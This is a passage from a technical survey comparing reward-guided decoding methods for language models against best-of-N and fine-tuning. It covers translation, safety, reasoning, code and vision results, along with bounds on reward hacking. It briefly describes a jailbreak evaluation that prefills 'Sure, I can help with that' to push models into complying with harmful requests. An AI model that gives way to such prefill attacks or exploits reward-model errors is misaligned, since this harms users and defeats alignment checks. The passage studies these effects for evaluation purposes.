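The case for GenARM is stronger when the base model is much larger than the reward model. Xu and colleagues tested this on AlpacaEval 2, using one 7-billion-parameter reward model to guide Tulu 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They trained an ordinary 7-billion-parameter reward model for ARGS and best-of-16. They report both the raw win rate from an automatic judge and a length-controlled one, which corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers.

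When each method was compared against Tulu 2 7B, GenARM did better than ARGS and best-of-16 at every model size. It also beat DPO at 7 billion parameters and nearly matched it at 13 billion. At 70 billion, it achieved more than 70% of DPO's improvement over the untuned model. Estimated by parameter count, GenARM adds 10% to the compute needed to run a 70-billion-parameter model, while best-of-16 multiplies it by about 18, including the reward model.

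These results were weaker when responses were compared with GPT-4's. At 70 billion parameters, GenARM recovered just over 60% of DPO's improvement in length-controlled win rate and 50% in raw win rate. Best-of-16 beat both GenARM and the 70-billion-parameter DPO model on the length-controlled rate, but GenARM stayed ahead of best-of-16 on the raw rate. Xu and colleagues attribute this to length, since best-of-16's answers were much shorter than GPT-4's and the correction favors shorter answers. They give more weight to direct comparisons between GenARM and best-of-16, which GenARM won at every model size on both measures.

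Best-of-16 and GenARM also used different reward models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the decoding method. Some of GenARM's lead could come from having a reward model that scores complete responses better. In Qiu and colleagues' tests, best-of-128 improved when a DPO model's score replaced an ordinary reward model's. Ranking the 16 samples with GenARM's reward model would have controlled for this, and it was possible because that model gives every complete response a log-probability.

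### A tokenwise method that matched best-of-128

Mudgal and colleagues found little benefit from tokenwise control on helpfulness and harmlessness, but *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* reports a large benefit from nearly the same decoding rule. It used LLaMA base models with 7 billion parameters and GPT-4 as the judge. On summaries, GPT-4 preferred the guided text to the unguided text in 75% of comparisons, to PPO's in 60% and to best-of-128's in 49%. On HH-RLHF dialogue, the guided replies won 55% of comparisons against DPO and were about level with best-of-128.

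The scorers most likely explain the difference. The two papers trained them differently, and those used in controlled decoding were much less accurate than the reward model they learned from. In the dialogue test from *Value Augmented Sampling*, replacing the usual value model with a 1-billion-parameter one lowered quality, though the guided replies still won 68% of comparisons against the unguided model's.

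The method used at most a sixth of the computation of best-of-128. If the value model had 7 billion parameters, scoring a shortlist of 20 would take about 21 times the arithmetic of unguided decoding. Best-of-19 with the 0.8-billion-parameter reward model that the paper used on some tasks would take about the same amount. Matching best-of-128 with less computation is a real gain, but a comparison at equal computation would have shown how large it is.

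### How the choice of judge changes the result

In the ARGS experiments, the same reward model guided the decoder and scored the output, so replies that exploited the model's flaws would have scored higher. Rashid and colleagues avoided this by scoring PARGS with a separate model, but best-of-10 may have used that scoring model to choose its replies, which would inflate its reward. GPT-4 also favored best-of-10 on dialogue and UltraFeedback, which suggests that its lead there is real but smaller than the rewards imply.

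Fine-tuned models can also earn more reward without producing the preferred responses. In *Value Augmented Sampling*, PPO earned more reward for concise summaries than the guided decoder did, but GPT-4 preferred the guided summaries 56% of the time.

An independent judge can still be biased. The prompt that Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4 for the dialogue test asked it to consider the level of detail, which may favour longer replies up to the 128-token limit. Mudgal and colleagues found that steering for helpfulness and harmlessness made replies longer. Adding a negative reward for length kept the average length unchanged but lowered the win rate. Either longer replies were more helpful or the judge, PaLM 2-L, preferred length for its own sake, and we can't tell which from the win rate.

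Short answers also favour guided decoding because scoring errors accumulate little over 128 tokens. A method's lead at that length may therefore not hold in longer text, as the failure of ARGS on AlpacaEval 2 suggests.

### How strong the rivals were

Comparisons with best-of-N depend on N, because the best score rises slowly as N grows. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 10 samples is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 16 is 1.8 and the best of 128 is 2.6. The PARGS evaluation used best-of-10 and the GenARM evaluation used best-of-16. PARGS lost to best-of-10 on two of three tasks, and a larger N would probably have widened those losses and might have reversed its narrow lead on summaries.

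A weak reward model limits how much best-of-N can gain. A weak scorer can hurt a guided decoder more, because the decoder moves further from the base model. On dialogue, PARGS used a scorer about 20 times smaller than Llama-2-7B and lost to best-of-10 by a wide margin.

Researchers also have to choose what counts as cost:

- **KL divergence.** Best-of-K beat blockwise decoding on helpfulness at equal divergence, but generated far more text to get there.
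- **Arithmetic.** By Rashid and colleagues' estimate, PARGS used much less than best-of-10 on Llama-2-7B.
- **Waiting time.** Best-of-N can generate its samples in parallel, while a decoder that scores every token adds work at every step.
- **Training.** DPO and PPO need a new training run for each base model. A guided decoder needs a scorer, which may be small and may work for several models.

Results for trained baselines vary at least as much as results for best-of-N. *Value Augmented Sampling* reports poor PPO results on HH-RLHF across three implementations and more than 20 settings. PPO was one of the weakest methods in that test, but it was the best method in Rashid and colleagues' test on GPT-2 summaries. A method may therefore beat PPO only because PPO is hard to run well.

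Guided decoding has a clearer advantage over fine-tuning when the objective keeps changing. For GenARM, Xu and colleagues trained separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, then varied their weights during decoding with Alpaca-7B. On 500 prompts judged by GPT-4, GenARM gave better combinations of the two qualities than averaging the parameters of two DPO models, and about the same as a separate reinforcement learning run for each balance. In *Value Augmented Sampling*, PPO training on three summary rewards at once swung between them and ended up favouring one, while adding three separately trained value functions improved all three.

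### A theoretical limit on best-of-N

These experiments compare specific reward models at specific settings. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind DeAL, study how well any method could do with an imperfect reward model.

They assume that every response has an unobserved true reward, and that the reward model's error is small on average over the base model's responses. Let ε be the root-mean-square error. The benchmark is some better policy π*. C measures how far π* is from the base model by averaging, over the responses that π* writes, how many times more likely each response is under π* than under the base model. If π* is the base model restricted to its best fifth of responses, every ratio is 5, so C = 5.

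With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-N falls short of π* by at most

C / N + ε · √N.

The first term shrinks as N grows because with more samples, at least one is more likely to be as good as the responses of π*. The second term grows because best-of-N can make a response up to N times as likely as it is under the base model. The average squared error on the responses it picks can then be up to N times larger than on the base model's responses, so the error can be up to √N times larger.

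The best N is roughly (C/ε)^(2/3), which gives a shortfall of about (C · ε²)^(1/3). For C = 5 and ε = 0.01, that means 63 samples and a shortfall of 0.08. No method can guarantee a shortfall below about √C · ε, or 0.02 here. Huang and colleagues prove that for some combinations of base model and rewards, best-of-N does no better than the (C · ε²)^(1/3) rate, whatever N is.

The gap nearly disappears when π* never raises any single response's probability by much more than the average ratio C. One example is the best-fifth policy, where no ratio exceeds 5. Another is any task with right and wrong answers, where the ideal policy is the base model restricted to its correct answers. In these cases, best-of-N is close to optimal if N is well chosen.

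For the harder cases, they propose a method called InferenceTimePessimism. It gives each sampled response a weight of

max( 0, (r − c) / β ),

where r is the reward model's score, β sets the strength and c is a cutoff that makes the average weight equal to 1. It then accepts responses at random in proportion to these weights. Doubling a response's lead over the cutoff doubles its weight, whereas an exponential rule would square it, so one badly overrated response has less influence. The method matches the best possible rate, and for a fixed β, more samples never push it below its guaranteed level.

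In their tests on school maths problems with Phi-3-Mini, best-of-8,192 with a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6%, while the new method raised it by 0.9%. With reward models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, the two methods were within a point of each other. They tuned β but left N at 8,192, so the comparison shows that too large an N can hurt accuracy more than it shows a flaw in well-tuned best-of-N.

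### The 2026 reply: count wins instead of reward

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026), a reply to that paper that also has Adam Block as an author, argues that average true reward is often the wrong target. People usually say which of two responses they prefer, and nobody observes a numerical true reward. Multiplying all the reward model's scores by three also changes its average squared error, but best-of-N would still pick the same response.

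They measure success by the win rate, the chance that the chosen response beats a random one from the base model, with ties counting half. They measure the reward model's error, e, by how often it orders two base-model responses differently from the true preference. Under these definitions, best-of-N falls short of π* by at most about

N · e · log(1/e) + (the share of π* that lies out of reach).

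Best-of-N cannot reproduce the part of π*'s probability for a response that exceeds about N times the base model's probability. Sriraman and Block also prove a lower bound for all methods that only sample complete responses and score them. The bound matches this formula up to the logarithm, so best-of-N with the right N is essentially optimal among these methods for the win rate.

"Optimal" here refers to the worst case. The bound is informative only if it is below 1, the largest possible shortfall. At N = 16, its first term is about 0.7 for an error rate of 1% and 5.5 for an error rate of 25%. Reward models typically agree with people on 70% to 90% of held-out pairs. Some of the disagreement reflects inconsistent human choices, but few reward models are likely to reach a 1% error rate. The theorem explains why tuned best-of-N is hard to beat in principle, but it doesn't predict the result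 with a typical reward model at N = 16.

A large N still risks reward hacking when performance is measured by win rate. Sriraman and Block propose drawing many samples and returning a random one from the top fraction, such as the best 50 of 1,000 responses. If that fraction stays the same, drawing more samples doesn't increase the bound on reward hacking. Sriraman and Block also prove that InferenceTimePessimism can do arbitrarily worse than this method on win rate.

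The two papers' results are compatible because they count mistakes differently. Suppose a method gives a slightly better reply than the base model 99 times out of 100 and a dangerous one the other time, so its win rate is about 99%. If the dangerous reply does a thousand times as much harm as each better reply does good, the method's average reward is lower than the base model's. Win rate suits a general comparison of chat replies, but average reward matters more when a few replies could do serious harm.

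### What the theory means for tokenwise methods

Both analyses consider methods that sample whole responses independently. Tokenwise and blockwise decoders choose each token or block based on the text so far, so neither paper proves that best-of-N beats them. Sriraman and Block leave such adaptive sampling as an open question.

The restriction to whole samples matters most for computation. A method limited to whole samples provably needs roughly M of them to compete with a policy that makes good responses M times as likely. A blockwise decoder can achieve a larger increase with less text. With K = 6 candidates per block and three blocks, it can make a response up to 6³ = 216 times as likely as the base model does, while best-of-6 generates about as much text and can make it at most 6 times as likely.

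The same reach makes scoring errors more dangerous. The reward-hacking term rests on the argument that if a method makes any response at most R times as likely, it can multiply the reward model's error rate by at most about R. R is 6 for best-of-6 and 216 for the blockwise decoder. These are worst cases, but they suggest that a decoder with more reach needs a more accurate scorer to be safe. Scorers for unfinished text are usually less accurate than scorers for complete responses.

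The limits on what any method can learn from a flawed reward model probably apply to guided decoders too. Both papers prove these limits by fixing the method and then choosing a true reward that exposes its mistakes, and this works however the method generates text. A prefix scorer that learned everything from a reward model, as CD-Q did, can't recover preferences that the reward model got wrong. PARGS and GenARM learn directly from preference pairs, so their errors may differ from those of an ordinary reward model, but they still make some.

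The result about average reward also applies to the target of guided decoding, the KL-regularized response-level optimum described earlier. Huang and colleagues point out that this optimum can miss the best possible rate at every guidance strength. Even a decoder with exact soft values could therefore put too much weight on overrated responses. It could avoid this by sampling from the InferenceTimePessimism distribution instead, since the same derivation works for any weights on complete responses. The score for a prefix would then come from the average of those weights over its continuations, rather than the average of exp(λr).

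### The comparisons side by side

In the table, three numbers separated by slashes are the percentages of comparisons that the guided method won, tied and lost.

| Study and task | Base model | Judge | Against best-of-N | Against fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mudgal and colleagues (2024), reply length | PaLM 2-XXS | Length itself | Blockwise K = 6 level with best-of-50 | Ahead of PPO, DPO and IPO |
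| Mudgal and colleagues (2024), helpfulness and harmlessness | PaLM 2-XXS | PaLM 2-L | Behind at equal KL | Blockwise ahead of PPO and IPO; tokenwise gained little |
| Mudgal and colleagues (2024), summaries | PaLM 2-XXS | PaLM 2-L | Behind at equal KL | Blockwise ahead of IPO |
| Rashid and colleagues (2024), summaries | GPT-2 Large | Separate reward model; GPT-4 | 2.36 to 2.20 at N = 10; 55 / 0 / 45 | 2.36 to DPO's 0.81 and PPO's 2.41 |
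| Rashid and colleagues (2024), dialogue | Llama-2-7B | Separate reward model; GPT-4 | −0.88 to 0.17 at N = 10; 36 / 11 / 53 | −0.88 to DPO's −0.79; 27 / 14 / 59 |
| Rashid and colleagues (2024), UltraFeedback | Zephyr-7B | Separate reward model; GPT-4 | 0.21 to 1.15 at N = 10; 29 / 19 / 52 | 0.21 to DPO's −0.57; 65 / 7 / 28 |
| Xu and colleagues (2024), dialogue | LLaMA-7B | GPT-4 | – | Level with DPO; 48 / 7 / 45 |
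| Xu and colleagues (2024), AlpacaEval 2 | Tulu 2, 7 to 70 billion parameters | AlpacaEval's automatic judge | Ahead of best-of-16, except on length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 | Ahead of DPO at 7 billion, close at 13 billion; 50% to just over 70% of DPO's gain at 70 billion |
| *Value Augmented Sampling* (2024), summaries | LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | GPT-4 | Won 49% against best-of-128 | Won 60% against PPO |
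| *Value Augmented Sampling* (2024), dialogue | Llama-2-7B | GPT-4 | About level with best-of-128 | Won 55% against DPO |

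## Do the gains hold for long answers, reasoning, code and newer models?

The researchers who proposed these methods ran most of the comparisons, usually on replies of about 128 tokens. Since 2025, other teams have run ARGS and GenARM as baselines on newer models and harder tasks. Those teams were promoting rival methods and had little incentive to tune the baselines well, so it matters how they chose the baselines' settings.

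### Long translations and long replies

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Alignment for Large Language Models via Textual Model Predictive Control*, ran both methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In their own method, TMPC, the model writes complete drafts, a reward model scores segments of a few sentences, and the best segments go into the next prompt for the model to build on. After three rounds of three drafts each, TMPC returns the highest-scoring draft.

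The first task was translating Chinese literary passages of up to 1,024 tokens. The table shows scores out of 100 from a learned translation metric and, in brackets, the share of sentences with no counterpart in the other language. A missing counterpart often means that the model omitted or added something.

| Method | Into English | Into German | Into Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 84.4 (10%) | 89.0 (4%) | 86.3 (4%) |
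| ARGS | 64.0 (32%) | 52.0 (40%) | 43.0 (33%) |
| GenARM | 61.2 (35%) | 61.0 (35%) | 55.7 (40%) |
| Best-of-60 | 91.0 (4%) | 82.7 (11%) | 84.9 (4%) |
| DPO | 90.2 (1%) | 93.5 (0%) | 82.2 (7%) |
| TMPC | 94.6 (0%) | 91.7 (2%) | 91.5 (1%) |

Both tokenwise methods did far worse than no guidance. But Wang and colleagues ran ARGS at w = 1.5 and k = 10, the values that Khanov and colleagues picked for LLaMA-7B and 128-token replies. Xu and colleagues had already found that ARGS produced gibberish at that weight on general instructions. Wang and colleagues don't report the guidance strength they used for GenARM.

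The reward model may also be at fault. Best-of-60 doesn't use a guidance strength, so a badly chosen one can't explain why it scored below the unguided model in German and Russian. To make the training pairs, Llama, Gemma 2 and GPT-4o translated the same passages, and an automatic metric picked the best and worst versions. GPT-4o's version was best 63% of the time in English and 91% of the time in German and Russian. A reward model that had only learned to recognise GPT-4o's writing would therefore get at least 91% of the German and Russian pairs right, but it would be little use for choosing among Llama's own translations. This is a guess, but it fits with best-of-60 helping only in English.

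The second task used the HH-RLHF prompts with the longest preferred replies, close to 1,024 tokens. Best-of-20 was the strongest run-time baseline, ahead of ARGS and GenARM, but GPT-4 preferred TMPC when comparing the two directly. The baselines seem to have been ranked by average reward from the same model that guided ARGS, best-of-20 and TMPC. This measure put GenARM at a disadvantage because it used its own reward model.

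### ARGS with a tuned weight

Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models*, tuned ARGS only coarsely. They tried weights from 0.00001 to 1,000 in factors of ten and kept the one with the highest reward on ten training prompts. Other teams have settled on weights between 0.4 and 1.5, a range that includes only one of the values they tried.

ARGS was tested on 1,000 prompts in 12 settings, which combined two datasets, two reward models and three base models (Llama-3-8B, Vicuna-7B and Gemma-3-4B). Its reward was lower than that of best-of-1,024 in all 12, by between 1.6 and 10.2 points. Some gap is expected because best-of-1,024 generates 1,024 times as much text, but ARGS also produced less coherent text in all eight settings with Vicuna or Gemma. Coherence, measured as Khanov and colleagues did by the similarity between prompt and reply, was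 below 0.3 for ARGS and above 0.6 for best-of-1,024.

With Llama-3-8B, the replies stayed closer to the topic, and ARGS probably helped. Kanai and colleagues give no score for the unguided model, but RE-Control, another baseline, stayed within 0.2 nats of it and can serve as a substitute. On 100 prompts, the reward was −9.30 for RE-Control and −5.11 for ARGS, but ARGS diverged from the base model by 79 nats. Best-of-1,024 can't diverge by more than 5.9 nats, yet its reward was higher than ARGS's on the full set of prompts. Kanai and colleagues blame the complete-response reward model, which they consider unsuitable for scoring single tokens.

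### Steering only at uncertain tokens

The fairest test of ARGS on newer models comes from *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (June 2026), which chose the settings of every baseline by grid search. The paper's own method leaves most tokens alone. It watches the entropy of the base model's next-token distribution and intervenes when the entropy reaches a threshold, 1.5 for chat and safety prompts and 2 for reasoning. In nats, 1.5 is the entropy of an even choice among four or five tokens. At such a position the decoder does the following:

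1. The base model writes greedily until the next uncertain position, which gives a first candidate segment.
2. The reward model scores the segment. One backward pass through the reward model then estimates how the reward would change if any other token in the vocabulary took the place of the segment's first token.
3. The decoder puts the most promising token at the start, and the base model writes the rest of the segment again.
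4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until there are up to eight versions, and the decoder keeps the one with the highest reward.

The new first token comes from the reward model's gradient, so it doesn't have to be on the base model's shortlist. In the carpet example, "sprinkle" could be chosen even if the base model ranked it sixtieth. The published formula appears to have the wrong sign, since it would pick the token with the worst predicted effect on the reward. The reported gains suggest the code uses the correct sign.

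The main experiment paired Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with an 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2, one of the strongest open reward models of 2025. There were five tests:

- **HEx-PHI** consists of harmful requests. The researchers started each answer with "Sure, I can help with that" to push the model into complying.
- **XSTest** measures how often the model refuses safe requests.
- **HH-RLHF** contributed 150 prompts, with Gemini 2.5 Pro rating the replies.
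- **ARC-Challenge** and **MMLU-Pro** are multiple-choice reasoning tests, with 100 and 210 questions and answers of up to 1,024 tokens.

Rejection sampling here applies the CARDS acceptance rule to complete responses, with a fixed threshold.

| Test | No guidance | ARGS | Rejection sampling | Best-of-64 | Gradient-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEx-PHI, successful attacks (lower is better) | 54.0% | 43.1% | 47.1% | 34.3% | 26.2% |
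| XSTest, refusals (lower is better) | 6.0% | 4.0% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| HH-RLHF, rating out of 10 | 8.03 | 8.12 | 8.57 | 8.67 | 8.75 |
| ARC-Challenge, accuracy | 84.0% | 92.0% | 92.3% | 92.8% | 94.3% |
| MMLU-Pro, accuracy | 44.1% | 51.4% | 53.2% | 52.5% | 54.0% |

With a tuned weight of 0.5 (1.0 on HH-RLHF), ARGS improved on the unguided model but trailed best-of-64 in all five tests. On HEx-PHI it was 9 points behind best-of-64 and about 8 behind CARDS, which scores whole segments with the same reward model. A refusal that follows "Sure, I can help with that" may take several words to become recognizable, so scoring a single added token would give little information about it.

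The gradient accounts for much of the new method's lead on HEx-PHI. Without it, the method only picks the best of several sampled segments, and the attack success rate rises from 26% to 38%. Attacks also succeed more often when the decoder intervenes less. Raising the threshold from 1.5 to 2 cut inserted tokens from about 10% of the text to 6%, and attacks succeeded 38% of the time on a subset of 100 prompts, compared with 26% at 1.5.

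Guidance has less room to help with newer base models. Without it, 25% of the same attacks succeeded against Qwen3-8B, about half the rate for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Best-of-64 lowered this to 14% and the gradient-guided method to 11%, a difference of three prompts out of 100. ARGS wasn't run on this model.

### Reasoning, where errors can show before the end

ARGS, a tokenwise method, raised accuracy by 8 points on ARC-Challenge and 7 on MMLU-Pro, even though a multiple-choice answer can be judged only once the model has given it. It came within about a point of best-of-64, but with so few questions, each score has a standard error of about 3 points, so the experiment can't show which of the two is better. A likely reason for the gain is that a wrong answer often begins with a wrong step, which a strong reward model can detect when it appears.

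Whether the gains hold depends on the models. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and a 3-billion-parameter reward model, ARGS raised ARC-Challenge accuracy from 80.0% to 84.0% but lowered MMLU-Pro accuracy from 39.5% to 37.3%. Best-of-64 reached 86.0% on ARC-Challenge and 44.2% on MMLU-Pro.

Even the stronger reward model can mislead a search. As N increased toward 48 on MMLU-Pro, the reward of the best-of-N answers kept rising, but their accuracy peaked and then fell. The gradient-guided method became more accurate with each increase in refinement steps, up to eight. It compares far fewer candidates, so it is less prone to selecting answers whose rewards are overestimated.

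Long answers also make ARGS slow. With a shortlist of 25 candidates for each token, the reward model may have to score 25,600 candidates for a 1,024-token answer.

| Method | Minutes for 100 MMLU-Pro questions |
|---|---|
| ARGS | 1,455 |
| Best-of-64 | 1,293 |
| Rejection sampling | 567 |
| Gradient-guided | 367 |

Wang and colleagues measured a similar slowdown on long HH-RLHF replies. ARGS took 363 seconds per reply, compared with 8 seconds for the unguided model. GenARM took 16 seconds, but on a faster GPU. ARGS would probably run faster if its implementation stored the reward model's representations of the prefix.

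### Code, where half a program passes no tests

Wang and colleagues left ARGS and GenARM out of their programming test because they think whether code works depends on the whole program. Their reward was the share of unit tests that a program passes. An unfinished program usually passes none, so a tokenwise decoder using this reward would score every candidate the same until the last few tokens. The same failure occurs in Rashid and colleagues' counterexample, where the entire reward comes from the last token.

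The argument applies to rewards that can be computed only for finished code. It doesn't rule out a value function that predicts from a partial program how likely the finished one is to work, which Wang and colleagues didn't test. This would still be hard to predict, because a single wrong index can break an otherwise correct program.

TMPC solved 61% of 500 short Python problems from the MBPP benchmark, more than best-of-35 did. A method that revises whole answers using written criticism solved 48%. TMPC keeps snippets that pass some of the tests and asks the model to build on them. The tests that guided this search also appear to be the ones that scored it, so these rates measure how well each method searches when it can check its answers against the tests, not how often it would be right on a problem without tests.

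Reward models that read complete programs can also help with code. In *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* (May 2026), scoring finished drafts with a general reward model raised the share of HumanEval programming problems that Llama-3-8B solved from 30% to 51%.

### Models that have had no preference training

That paper examines how much reward guidance can recover from a pretrained model, one that has learned only to continue text. Given a question, such a model may write more questions instead of an answer. The paper uses energy-based decoding, which rewrites finished text from a random block boundary. The method starts from the best of four responses and attempts 12 rewrites.

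The strength is set relative to the spread of rewards among the first four responses. A rewrite that scores one standard deviation lower than the current text has a 3% chance of being accepted.

| Pretrained model | AlpacaEval 2 score | Accuracy on 500 maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 8.8 → 44.5 | 69.0% → 79.2% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 14.6 → 28.2 | 36.6% → 70.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.6 → 21.0 | 55.8% → 72.0% |
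| Mistral-7B | 2.2 → 7.2 | 1.0% → 3.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.5 → 3.9 | 1.6% → 4.2% |

The gains are large only where the pretrained model could already do much of the task. Part of the improvement is in format. Llama-3-8B put its final answer in the required box 3% of the time without guidance and 29% with it, but its accuracy rose by less than 3 points.

The paper compares the method only with direct decoding and power sampling, which sharpens the model's own distribution without a reward model. It doesn't include ARGS, GenARM or best-of-N. The rewrites start on average about halfway through the text, so the method generates roughly as much text as best-of-10, and a comparison with best-of-10 would have shown whether the rewriting adds anything. In the tuning runs, accuracy was 81.4% when the method started from the best of 25 responses and 79.2% at the usual settings, so plain reranking probably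 accounts for some of the gain. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the method took 11 times as long as direct decoding on the mathematics, science and programming tests. The reward model added little to that time, since one with 0.6 billion parameters worked about as well as one with 8 billion.

### Where a single token shows the problem

Tokenwise guidance has its clearest advantage when one word can reveal a fault, as in toxic comments or captions that mention objects missing from the picture. *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies GenARM's decoding rule to false mentions of objects. A 1.5-billion-parameter reward model guides LLaVA-1.5, a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images.

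The reward model was trained without human labels. The base model answered each question about several altered copies of the image, then merged its answers into one. The merged answer was the preferred response, and the answer to the original image was the rejected one. Training took 0.4 hours, compared with 6.8 hours or more for the fine-tuning methods tested.

Chen and colleagues report gains of 8.6% on MMVet, a general test of image understanding, and 6.7% on POPE, which asks yes-or-no questions about the objects in a picture. POPE is an easy case for a tokenwise method because the first token nearly determines the answer, so scoring that token is almost the same as scoring the whole response. A gain on POPE is therefore weak evidence that the method improves long descriptions.

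Translation is only partly a local task, because a wrong word is wrong as soon as it appears, but completeness can only be judged at the end. A reward model trained on finished translations may penalize every unfinished one for omissions. A decoder that adds whatever raises the score soonest could then skip ahead or invent an ending. This could explain the many unmatched sentences under ARGS, though GenARM's equally poor results would need another explanation.

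### Use in products

None of these five papers reports a product or service that uses tokenwise guidance. Researchers at NVIDIA, NTT and Alibaba's Qwen team worked on three of them, but those three describe experiments on openly available models and propose methods that score finished drafts or segments of drafts.
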